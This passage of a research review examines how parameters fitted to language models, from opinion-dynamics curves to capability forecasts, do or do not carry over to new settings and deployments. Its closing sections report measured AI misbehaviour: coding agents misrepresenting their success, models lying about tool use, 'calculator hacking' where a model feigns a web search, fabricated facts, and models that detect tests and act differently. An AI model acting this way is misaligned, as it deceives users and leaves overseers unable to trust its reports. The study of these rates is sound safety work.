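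A table measured once works for any group size here, because the prompt includes only the agent's own last five encounters, not the group's size. Size therefore affects the group's behaviour only through how random variation averages out. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiments, a larger group also meant a longer list in the prompt, which could change how each agent behaved. This difference in prompts may also explain why large groups often failed to agree in their experiments but agreed more predictably here.

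The table applies only to one prompt and one pair of words, in groups where all the agents are copies of the same model and any agent can meet any other. In a variant where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, group bias still appeared and grew with group size, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals occur there.

### One neighbour and many

It would take less compute to measure how strongly one agent influences another and calculate the group's behaviour from that. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested whether this works. The agents gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Yang varied a single neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far the agent's opinion moved. The slope of this relationship is the coupling gain, γ. If γ is 0.43, raising the neighbour's opinion by 20 points raises the agent's by 8.6.

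The coupling gain is a precise measurement, and rewording the prompt did not change it. It was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, with 95% intervals less than 0.025 wide. But it may not measure social influence, because an impersonal number in the prompt moved the models about as much as a neighbour's opinion did (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek, in a separate comparison).

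Groups also converged in the opposite order to the one the coupling gain predicted. Yang placed six agents with different opinions in a discussion conducted in ordinary sentences. Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the lowest gains, converged to an average spread of 3.0 and 4.6 points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, which had the highest, remained 59 to 76 points apart.

Yang then measured influence in a matching situation, recording how far an agent moved towards a group that argued for a different position in ordinary sentences. This group pull was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the other three models. It correctly identified which two models would converge, and the same split appeared with ten agents, with fewer connections between agents and with lopsided starting opinions. Picking two of the five models at random would succeed one time in ten, so this is modest evidence.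 A larger comparison of 16 models supports it. Group pull and the final spread of opinions had a correlation of −0.70 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.48), so group pull accounts for about half the variation in spread. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception, with a high group pull but little convergence.

The reversal is surprising because classical opinion models assume that influences add up or average out, so an agent that moves for one neighbour should move at least as far for five who agree with each other. With plain numbers, Claude's response did rise, from 0.15 with one neighbour to 0.42 with five. With written arguments, DeepSeek hardly moved for a group but moved readily for one neighbour (0.27), so the change from numbers to sentences cannot be the whole explanation.

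Whether this is a general pattern is uncertain. Across 15 models, those with a larger coupling gain tended to have a smaller group pull (rank correlation −0.48). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation that strong about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so Yang calls the result suggestive. Chance would much less often produce a correlation as strong as the one between group pull and convergence (p = 0.008). The advice to measure influence in the kind of group one wants to predict is based on this stronger evidence.

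### Averaging or prior belief?

A group can agree without its members influencing each other. If every agent already believes that the Earth is round, the group will agree on it whatever the agents say to each other. Fitting a conformity parameter to such a discussion would wrongly attribute the agreement to influence.

Yang separates the two explanations by starting the same group from different average opinions. Suppose a model's prior belief, the rating it gives when asked alone, is p, and the group's average opinion starts at m₀. The final average is then

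m_final = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp

where κ runs from 0 for pure averaging to 1 for a group that always ends at the prior. With p = 2 and m₀ = 50, the group ends at 50 if κ is 0, at 26 if κ is one half and at 2 if κ is 1. One run is not enough to tell these apart when the group happens to start near the prior. Over several starting points, a plot of final against initial averages has a slope of 1 − κ, so a slope near 1 indicates averaging and a slope near 0 indicates prior belief.

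On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, agents from all four models in this test averaged their opinions, and each group's final opinion was within 1.5 points of its starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved about 46 points towards rejection, DeepSeek groups moved 18, and Gemini groups did not move.

The flat-Earth result could be distorted by the limit of the scale, because the prior lies at the bottom, where opinions can only move up. Yang therefore added facts with answers in the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is 71%. Qwen groups converged on 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, which a limit at the end of the scale cannot explain. Claude and GPT-5.5 had slopes close to zero on this question too, while DeepSeek and Gemini again averaged. On a question about the share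 of water in the body, Claude and GPT-5.5 had slopes of 0.72 that varied a lot between runs. Each slope comes from just three repetitions, which is enough to make the clear cases convincing but not the intermediate ones.

Yang used the test to re-examine a 2023 simulation by Chuang and colleagues, who had attributed consensus among agents to an inherent tendency towards accuracy. Yang's results suggest that this explanation conflated averaging, which produces consensus on debatable claims, with the model's own knowledge, which produces it on settled ones.

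### Classical opinion models and free discussion

Sociologists and statisticians developed several equations for how people influence each other through a network. In the simplest, by Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, and under mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness, a permanent pull towards each person's initial opinion, which usually prevents full agreement.

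Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested which of these ingredients matter for language models. Thirty agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control by posting messages that only their neighbours in a network could see. Another program scored each message from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). Their main equation was

z(t + 1) = λ_avg Wz(t) + λ₀z(0) + λ_b b

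where z is the list of opinions, W contains the weights that agents give to themselves and their neighbours, z(0) is the list of initial opinions, and b is an opinion towards which all agents drift. The three λ weights add up to 1. Another version gave more weight to neighbours with similar opinions.

The common drift b mattered most. In discussions left out of the fit, including it reduced the error in the group's average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. It helped Gemma 3 on two of the three topics. Stubbornness and a preference for similar opinions added little. A baseline in which agents ignored each other did very well, with the lowest error for several combinations of model and topic.

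Agents can have very little influence on each other. In the fit for Llama 3.1 on gun control, the weight on neighbours is 0.004, compared with 0.038 on initial opinions and 0.289 on the common opinion b, which is 0.85. If all 30 agents started at −1, the equation predicts they would end at 0.63, and if all started at 1, they would end at 0.87. The slope in Yang's test is therefore about 0.12, so the model's prior belief determines nearly all of the result.

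The weight on neighbours also depends on the topic:

| Weight on neighbours | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.081 | 0.165 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.172 |

Gemma 3 was the most responsive model to its neighbours on gun control and the least responsive on vaccines, so which model conforms most depends on the subject. The network mattered less. Giving each connection its own weight reduced the error on the fitted discussions but brought little or no improvement on new ones.

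Probine and colleagues warn that b may reflect the prompt and the scoring method as well as the model's convictions. The prompts also repeatedly restated each agent's assigned position, which could affect the estimates of bias and influence. Each comparison used only eight held-out starting configurations.

Other fits gave similar results. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equation to opinions over ten rounds, and the equation matched them closely. It was less accurate when fitted only to the early rounds and used to predict the later ones, because errors accumulated from round to round. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), Probine and colleagues compared networked agents' opinions on publicly debated topics with DeGroot's equation, and reported that the agents did not reach the consensus the equation predicts.

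### Bias and conformity on a grid

A bias can even imitate the physics of conformity. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid where each sees only its four nearest neighbours. This is no longer a mean-field model, since particular neighbours matter. Each agent answers "yes" or "no", and k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no. A logistic fit then separates the two influences:

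log-odds of yes = 2(h + Jk)

where J is the strength of conformity to the neighbours and h is the bias towards "yes". In all three small open models tested, h was much larger than J. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest conformity, with J of about 0.35 at the lowest sampling temperature, but its h was about 2.8. Even with all four neighbours saying no, these values give a 94% probability of yes. An observer would see a grid in almost complete agreement and could easily take it for conformity.

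Physicists often identify a type of collective behaviour by an exponent, which here describes how quickly the largest fluctuations of the group's average grow with the width of the grid. The exponent is 1.75 for the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet with neighbour interactions. Phi-4 mini gave 1.75 ± 0.13, and the other two models gave 1.02 and 2.01. Phi-4 mini's match has to be a coincidence, because its J, the strength of interaction between neighbours, was close to zero at every temperature. De Nobili attributes the match to a sudden fall in the model's bias as temperature rises.

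Using "yes" and "no" as labels probably exaggerates the importance of bias, since De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had to avoid them. The models are also small. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows that agreement and even a matching exponent can occur with almost no conformity.

### Groups of agents in real use

Nobody appears to have fitted a majority force to deployed agents and tested its predictions on them. The closest evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site launched in January 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote.

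*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) measured how the content of posts changed over the site's first weeks. The average content stabilised quickly, but individual posts stayed diverse. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no stable leaders or shared views emerged. This looks like weak conformity, but the study compared the wording and meaning of texts, not choices between two options, so it gives no value for β.

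In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed about 185,000 active agents until October 2026. Many patterns resembled those of human communities. For example, a few discussions attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post faded roughly in inverse proportion to its age. One difference was that a discussion with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. These site-wide totals don't show whether an agent is more likely to approve of something because others have.

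It is also unclear how much Moltbook's agents act on their own. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered early on, and that the site could not check whether an account was autonomous. Moltbook's agents have different instructions from their owners, remember earlier interactions and see a ranked selection of posts, whereas the agents in the majority-force experiments were identical, had no memory and saw a complete list of opinions. De Marzo described the experimental set-up to Dolan as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He warned against treating the results as evidence that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks, which also require them to divide the work and reason about each other's intentions.

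## What a close fit explains

A tanh curve closely matches how most of the tested language models respond to a majority. A fit like this can support three increasingly strong claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The curve may summarise the recorded responses in one number, predict responses that nobody has recorded yet, or identify the process that produced the recorded ones.

### Description, prediction and explanation

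In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Galit Shmueli (2010) distinguishes three aims of statistical modelling, which are description, prediction and explanation, and defines explanation as testing a causal theory. She gives examples from ecology, economics and epidemiology of researchers who inferred predictive power from measures such as R², computed on the data used to fit the model.

A model can also predict well even if its explanation is wrong. Navigators continued to use Ptolemy's astronomy long after astronomers had rejected its theory of the heavens. A true equation can even predict worse than a false one. Expected prediction error has three parts: noise that no equation can remove, bias from a wrong functional form, and variance from estimating parameters with limited data. Leaving out a real influence adds bias but removes the variance that comes from estimating it. By Shmueli's condition,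 leaving one influence out of a linear regression improves prediction on average if its true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. For example, if 25 observations give a standard error of 0.2 and the true effect is 0.1, the equation without that influence predicts better on average.

Bulut's results on coding agents may be an example of this. On SWE-bench Verified, a baseline that ignored scaffolds predicted scores slightly better than the model that included them, but this doesn't show that scaffolds make no difference.

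An explanation can also rely on causes that a forecaster cannot observe in time. Shmueli's example is an equation that relates today's air fares to today's oil price. The equation cannot forecast fares without a forecast of the oil price. Observational scaling laws have the same limitation because they need a finished language model's benchmark scores.

### Rival functional forms

Two equations can fit all the available data equally well and still give very different predictions beyond it. The exponential e^x and the logistic function σ(x) differ by only 5% at x = −3, which is less than the noise in most measurements. At x = 0 they equal 1 and 0.5, and at x = 2 they equal 7.4 and 0.88. They are close at low x because σ(x) equals e^x/(1 + e^x), and the denominator is close to 1 when e^x is small, so the early part of every logistic curve is approximately exponential.

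In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading language models released up to November 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was in June 2025. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they minimised the error in the horizon itself and METR minimised the error in its logarithm. They also say that the data alone are not enough to choose between the two curves, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

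Newer language models soon exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was under two hours, so the ceiling should be under about four hours. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for a version tested in March, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. These estimates come from a newer task set, but switching to it changed most older estimates only slightly. An exponential fit to the same 15 language models was also too low, giving only about three hours for February 2026. So although the sigmoid had a much smaller error on the fitted data, it was not the better forecast.

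Ge, Bastani and Bastani also proposed a more complex model, which multiplies one sigmoid for the abilities of base models by another for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. By then the leading language models had become too capable for METR's task set to measure well, so the original horizons are a poor test of this forecast. However, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November.

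The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four functional forms for how ability grows over time and finds that all four fit the data about equally well. A straight line in ability corresponds to an exponential in the horizon. The table gives the average forecast date for two horizons, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters associate the longer horizon, 125 years of human work, with fully automated programming.

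| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

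The straight line alone gives a range of 14 months for the date of the one-month horizon, while the three rising forms together give a range of 26 months. For the 125-year horizon, the ranges are 28 and 63 months. Under the saturating form, models may never reach either horizon. Even the wider ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known.

It is therefore best to fit several plausible forms, report how well each predicts held-out data, and give each forecast its own interval. The spread between forms should appear next to the error within each, but it is not a probability interval, since the true form may be one that nobody tried. The comparison should also include details of the fitting procedure. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty that METR later removed from its fitting procedure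 had tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak language models and lengthen those of strong ones, which exaggerates growth.

Held-out data can sometimes rule out a functional form within the fitted range. For example, Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve shared by all the language models, and it predicted held-out data better than the straight line. METR had earlier tried a separate curve for each model, which did no better than the straight line. The extra flexibility helped only when it was estimated from all the data.

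### From a shared curve to a shared mechanism

Agents and magnets follow the same equation, and it is tempting to conclude that they work in the same way. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An agent's choices follow a tanh curve in the average opinion of its group.
2. The atoms of a magnet follow the same curve in their average direction.
3. In the magnet, the curve results from a pull towards the average combined with random disturbance by heat.
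4. Only a process of that kind produces a tanh curve.
5. Therefore a process of that kind produces the agent's choices.

The argument fails because many other processes produce the same curve. For example, an agent might treat each opinion on the list as an independent clue that is right with probability q. If it then chooses each option with the probability that the option is right, its choices follow a tanh curve exactly, with

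β = (N/2) ln(q/(1 − q))

where N is the number of opinions. With 50 opinions, clues that are right just 52% of the time give β = 2.

The agent could instead always give the same answer to the same prompt, but switch opinions at a majority size that depends on the order of the names. If these switching points have a logistic distribution across prompts, the share of prompts on which it picks the first opinion follows the same curve.

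All three processes can fit equally well in a group of 50, but their predictions differ elsewhere. In the standard model of a magnet, β does not depend on the number of atoms. For the agent that weighs clues, β is four times as large with 200 opinions as with 50. For the agent with switching points, the same list always gives the same answer. In the experiments on majority force, β mostly fell or changed little as groups grew, which does not match the agent that weighs clues. Sampling temperature made little difference, which fits switching points better than random disturbance inside the agent.

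Power laws are no better as evidence of a mechanism, since an average of exponential curves can produce one.

### When the mechanism does not matter

Some predictions do not depend on a shared mechanism. The equation for the final majority, m* = tanh(βm*), holds for any group whose members respond along the tanh curve, whatever the cause. A physicist can therefore reject the fourth premise and still use the mathematics of magnets to predict the group's behaviour.

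In *Minimal Model Explanations*, the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) argue that such a model can also explain. Physicists can simulate a fluid as particles that hop between the points of a grid. The grid looks nothing like water, but the particles flow like water on a large scale. Batterman and Rice argue that the simulation explains the flow because physicists can show why the details that distinguish one fluid from another have no effect on large-scale flow, not because the simulation shares features with water. Systems that behave alike for this reason form a universality class. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes that membership of the same class justifies using an idealised model to explain a real system.

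Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this account does not capture the direction of explanation. Two systems in the same class resemble each other equally, yet we say that the grid explains the water, not the reverse. He also argues that the account may reduce to the view it was meant to replace, that a model explains its target through the features they share.

The defence requires more than a matching curve. A researcher would have to vary the details that distinguish agents from atoms, such as the wording of the prompt, the agents' memory and which other agents each one sees, and find that the group still behaves the same way. Ideally, she would also derive why these details have no effect. The evidence so far is mixed, since rewording the prompt preserved the shape of the curve but shifted its parameters enough to reverse some outcomes.

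Universality allows for such differences. Magnets made of different materials lose their magnetism at different temperatures but behave alike close to that point. But this also means that universality does not give the value of β for a new prompt, which evaluators usually need. The theory also describes very large systems, whereas many groups of agents have only a few dozen members. A matching exponent can also be a coincidence, as it was for the Phi-4 mini agents.

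### The Lucas critique

An equation that correctly describes behaviour under present conditions can fail as soon as someone acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against using large forecasting models to choose policies. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, a fitted relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In a simplified version of his model,

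output above normal = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and firms expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4%, they mistake part of the general price rise for higher demand for their own goods and produce 1% more than normal. Data from such years lie on a straight line, and extending it to 6% inflation gives 2% more output than normal. But if the government makes 6% its permanent policy, firms come to expect it and the gain disappears.

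The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, s is proportional to the share of unexpected price variation that is specific to a firm's own market. If general inflation becomes more erratic and this share drops from one half to one quarter, s also halves.

The fitted line may forecast well while the old policy lasts, so Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence about the effects of a new policy. He also noticed that forecasters stayed accurate by frequently refitting their equations and adjusting them to recent errors. Regularly recalibrating test items on newer language models similarly keeps predictions accurate, but it doesn't show what will happen after the next large change.

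The same problem arises for a language model whenever a change affects something that a fitted parameter depends on, even if the model has no expectations about policy. A new prompt can have this effect. In Yamin and colleagues' study of medical decisions, stating the probability of illness shifted the fitted costs. New tools can change the relative difficulty of tasks by making some much easier and leaving others as hard as before. Further training, for instance on code alone, can break the link between coding and reading scores that made one a good predictor of the other.

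Rewording a prompt can change the direction of a simulated effect. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used three language models to simulate 224 profiles of people who inject drugs, each under two housing conditions, and tested whether housing moved an outcome in the same direction after the prompt was reworded. For overdoses, the direction matched for 100% of profiles with DeepSeek v3.2, 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. For injecting in public, it matched for 100% with Claude and only 75% with DeepSeek. The low figures may partly reflect very small effects, because a change from no difference to a slight one counts as a mismatch.

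*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique than conventional simulated agents, because they can reason about a changed environment instead of following fixed rules. This may make them better stand-ins for people, but the critique still applies to parameters fitted to the language models' behaviour. If a model reasons about its new situation and acts differently, the old parameters no longer describe it.

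Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the parameters depend on the policy. Researchers can do this with prompts. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses behavioural profiles in the prompt as experimental treatments, and reports that they produce large shifts in parameters used in finance, in the directions theory predicts. An evaluator could measure β under fifty prompts and model how it varies with the prompts' features. Doing the same for training is harder, because there are few earlier training rounds to learn from and each may differ in kind from the last. Lucas thought the effects of one-off policies were unpredictable for much the same reason.

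### What gives a parameter explanatory weight

A parameter starts to explain behaviour when it correctly predicts the result of an intervention that was not used in the fit. Suppose β is 2 in a large group where most agents hold the first opinion, and an experimenter replaces some of them with programs that always support the second. If the programs make up 10% of the group, the mean-field equation predicts that the majority survives, with about 85% of the group still holding the first opinion. If they make up 20%, it predicts that the majority collapses and about 98% end up with the second. There would be no reason to expect a curve that only summarised the original responses to predict both results.

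Independent measurements of a parameter should also agree. Physicists trust temperature partly because thermometers that work on different principles give the same reading. Several parameters of language models fail this test. Altruism differed sharply between elicitation tasks and games, and two measures of social influence ranked language models in nearly opposite orders. Agreement is weaker evidence when both measurements use the same data. METR's horizons closely track Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, but both come from the same answers to the same tasks, so an error in those answers would affect both.

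*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) examined whether fitted parameters relate to behaviour as their names suggest. People and language models played an inspection game against an employer. One parameter measured how quickly a player learns from the employer's actions, and another measured how much the player allows for its own influence on the employer. If the names are accurate, fast learners should follow the employer's latest action more closely, and players who allow more for their influence should switch more often and earn more. All three relationships held for people, but only some held for language models, and those were weaker.

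This is not strong evidence that the parameters mean something else in language models. Each group consisted of repeated runs of one language model with one prompt, so the parameters hardly varied and could not correlate strongly with anything. Researchers would need to change the parameters deliberately, for example with different instructions, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

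### Transportability

Even a well-designed experiment's result applies only to its original setting until someone gives a reason to extend it. In *External Validity*, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2015) study when such a reason exists. They call a causal effect transportable if we can calculate it for a new population by combining experiments on the old population with observations of the new one.

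Their method starts with a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and extra marks show where the two populations may differ. Formal rules then determine whether the effect can be calculated for the new population, and from which measurements.

Suppose an experiment finds that a warning in the prompt cuts the rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points in short conversations and by 2 in long ones. In the experiment, 80% of conversations are short, so the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. In a new setting, only 30% are short. If the settings differ only in the mix of lengths, the effect there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. This calculation requires counting the short and long conversations in the new setting, but not repeating the experiment.

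The calculation fails if the new setting also changes how the language model responds to the warning at a given length, for instance if the model can now search the web. In the diagram, this change is marked on the response itself, and reweighting by length cannot correct for it. Reweighting is also wrong if the warning makes users leave early, because length is then partly an effect of the warning. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) provides a procedure that decides such cases for any selection diagram.

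Drawing the diagram requires knowledge of both settings, which a close fit in the old one does not provide. Researchers who don't know what has changed can collect a small sample in the new setting. *Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this to economists who use language models to label texts, after finding that the choice of model and prompt changed the size and even the sign of the resulting estimates. In the warning example, a small experiment on long conversations in the new setting would show whether the effect is still about 2 points.

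## From test parameters to deployed behaviour

A deployment differs from a test in many ways. Users send a different mix of prompts. Their conversations run longer, so each reply depends on more of what came before. Agents work with tools whose state, such as the files in a folder or the results of a web search, changes from day to day. The surrounding software adds instructions, memory and filters, which the developer keeps revising. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

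Rates of misbehaviour can differ widely even between two deployments. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agents seriously misrepresented their success 1.8% of the time in a public collection of sessions, but 0.1% of the time in sessions from Zhang's organisation, the research group Transluce. Each language model handled a different, non-random part of the data, so differences in users and tasks may not explain the whole gap.

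A longer conversation also gives a language model more chances to produce a harmful reply, even if its behaviour does not worsen. Tests built from long, real tasks may transfer better to deployment. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-running model after several incidents and turned the failures into tests. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, although it also strengthened other safeguards.

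### Two ways to forecast a rate of misbehaviour

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that compared forecasts made before a release with what happened after it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to invented facts, and used another language model to grade the replies.

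One forecast starts from test scores. For each of nine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI has a set of challenging prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Let x be a model's failure rate on these prompts and q its rate of the same misbehaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

ln q = α ln x + β

This is a behavioural model with two parameters for each kind of content. If α is 1, halving the failure rate on the test halves the rate in real use. If α is 0.5, the same halving cuts the rate in real use by only 29%. Williams and colleagues fitted each line to three releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and used it to forecast a fourth, GPT-5.4.

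With only three points to fit, the forecast can lie far outside their range. On prompts about non-violent crime, the three earlier models failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the time. In real use, they misbehaved in this way 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 times per 100,000 replies. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures has a slope of about 0.8. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts. Zero has no logarithm, so Williams and colleagues added half a failure to the count, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4. Because of the added half, the forecast also depends on the number of prompts in the test.

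Deployment simulation, the rival method, takes real conversations with the previous release, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that the grader marks as misbehaviour, so the method needs no equation. Because the prompts and earlier turns are real, it avoids most of the differences between a test and deployment. But it generates only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would react. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

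Williams and colleagues compared both methods with the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The last three behaviours had no challenging prompts.

| Behaviour | Actual rate | Simulation | Line from test scores | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
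| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

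The simulation's advantage is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, and over all 27 cases the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

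The forecast rates were also close to the actual ones. Over 60 forecasts (20 behaviours and three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. However, some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous rates are used as the forecast.

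Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than the previous rates. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. In 66% of these combinations, the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (p = 0.66), so the result did not support the hypothesis.

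A few common behaviours largely determine the result of this comparison because the score gives them the most weight. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. The other 17 behaviours made little difference. Williams and colleagues first entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting that one number raised p from 0.20 to 0.66.

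The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. This difference is partly a result of how the behaviours were divided, since the first group contains only those for which the previous rate was badly wrong. Still, a developer who assumes that nothing will change can never get a warning, whereas the simulation predicted that lying about tools would become much more common.

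The evidence against the line from test scores is stronger but not conclusive. The simulation scored better for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content, with p = 0.047. But Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in the line's forecasts after seeing the results, so they say the comparison is no longer confirmatory. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release were not significantly more accurate than either the line or the previous rates.

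The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming that the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. However, a retrospective test showed that an automated review of simulated replies would have found this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. The method may therefore be useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour even when it estimates their rates poorly.

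### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send different prompts to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between this second simulation and the actual rate must come from the simulated environment, because the prompts now come from the right period. The total error is a product of two factors:

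actual / forecast = (actual / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 12 and the actual rate is 30. The change in prompts then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5. The two effects can also partly cancel if one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

The environment mattered far more for the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since removed that difference.

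This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It also means that a rate of misbehaviour describes a language model together with its software, much as a coding score describes a model and its scaffold. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within a release than they changed between one release and the next, partly because OpenAI kept revising the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model.

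The small effect of prompts may not hold in other settings. The four releases were similar products only a few months apart, and the data excluded business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen after a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures would still require other methods, such as extreme-value forecasts.

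Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on the world. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used coding agents. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

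They then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the two apart would be wrong 50% of the time. Both the simulator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots. More convincingly, simulating GPT-5.4 this way gave rates of misbehaviour similar to its real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's actual rates.

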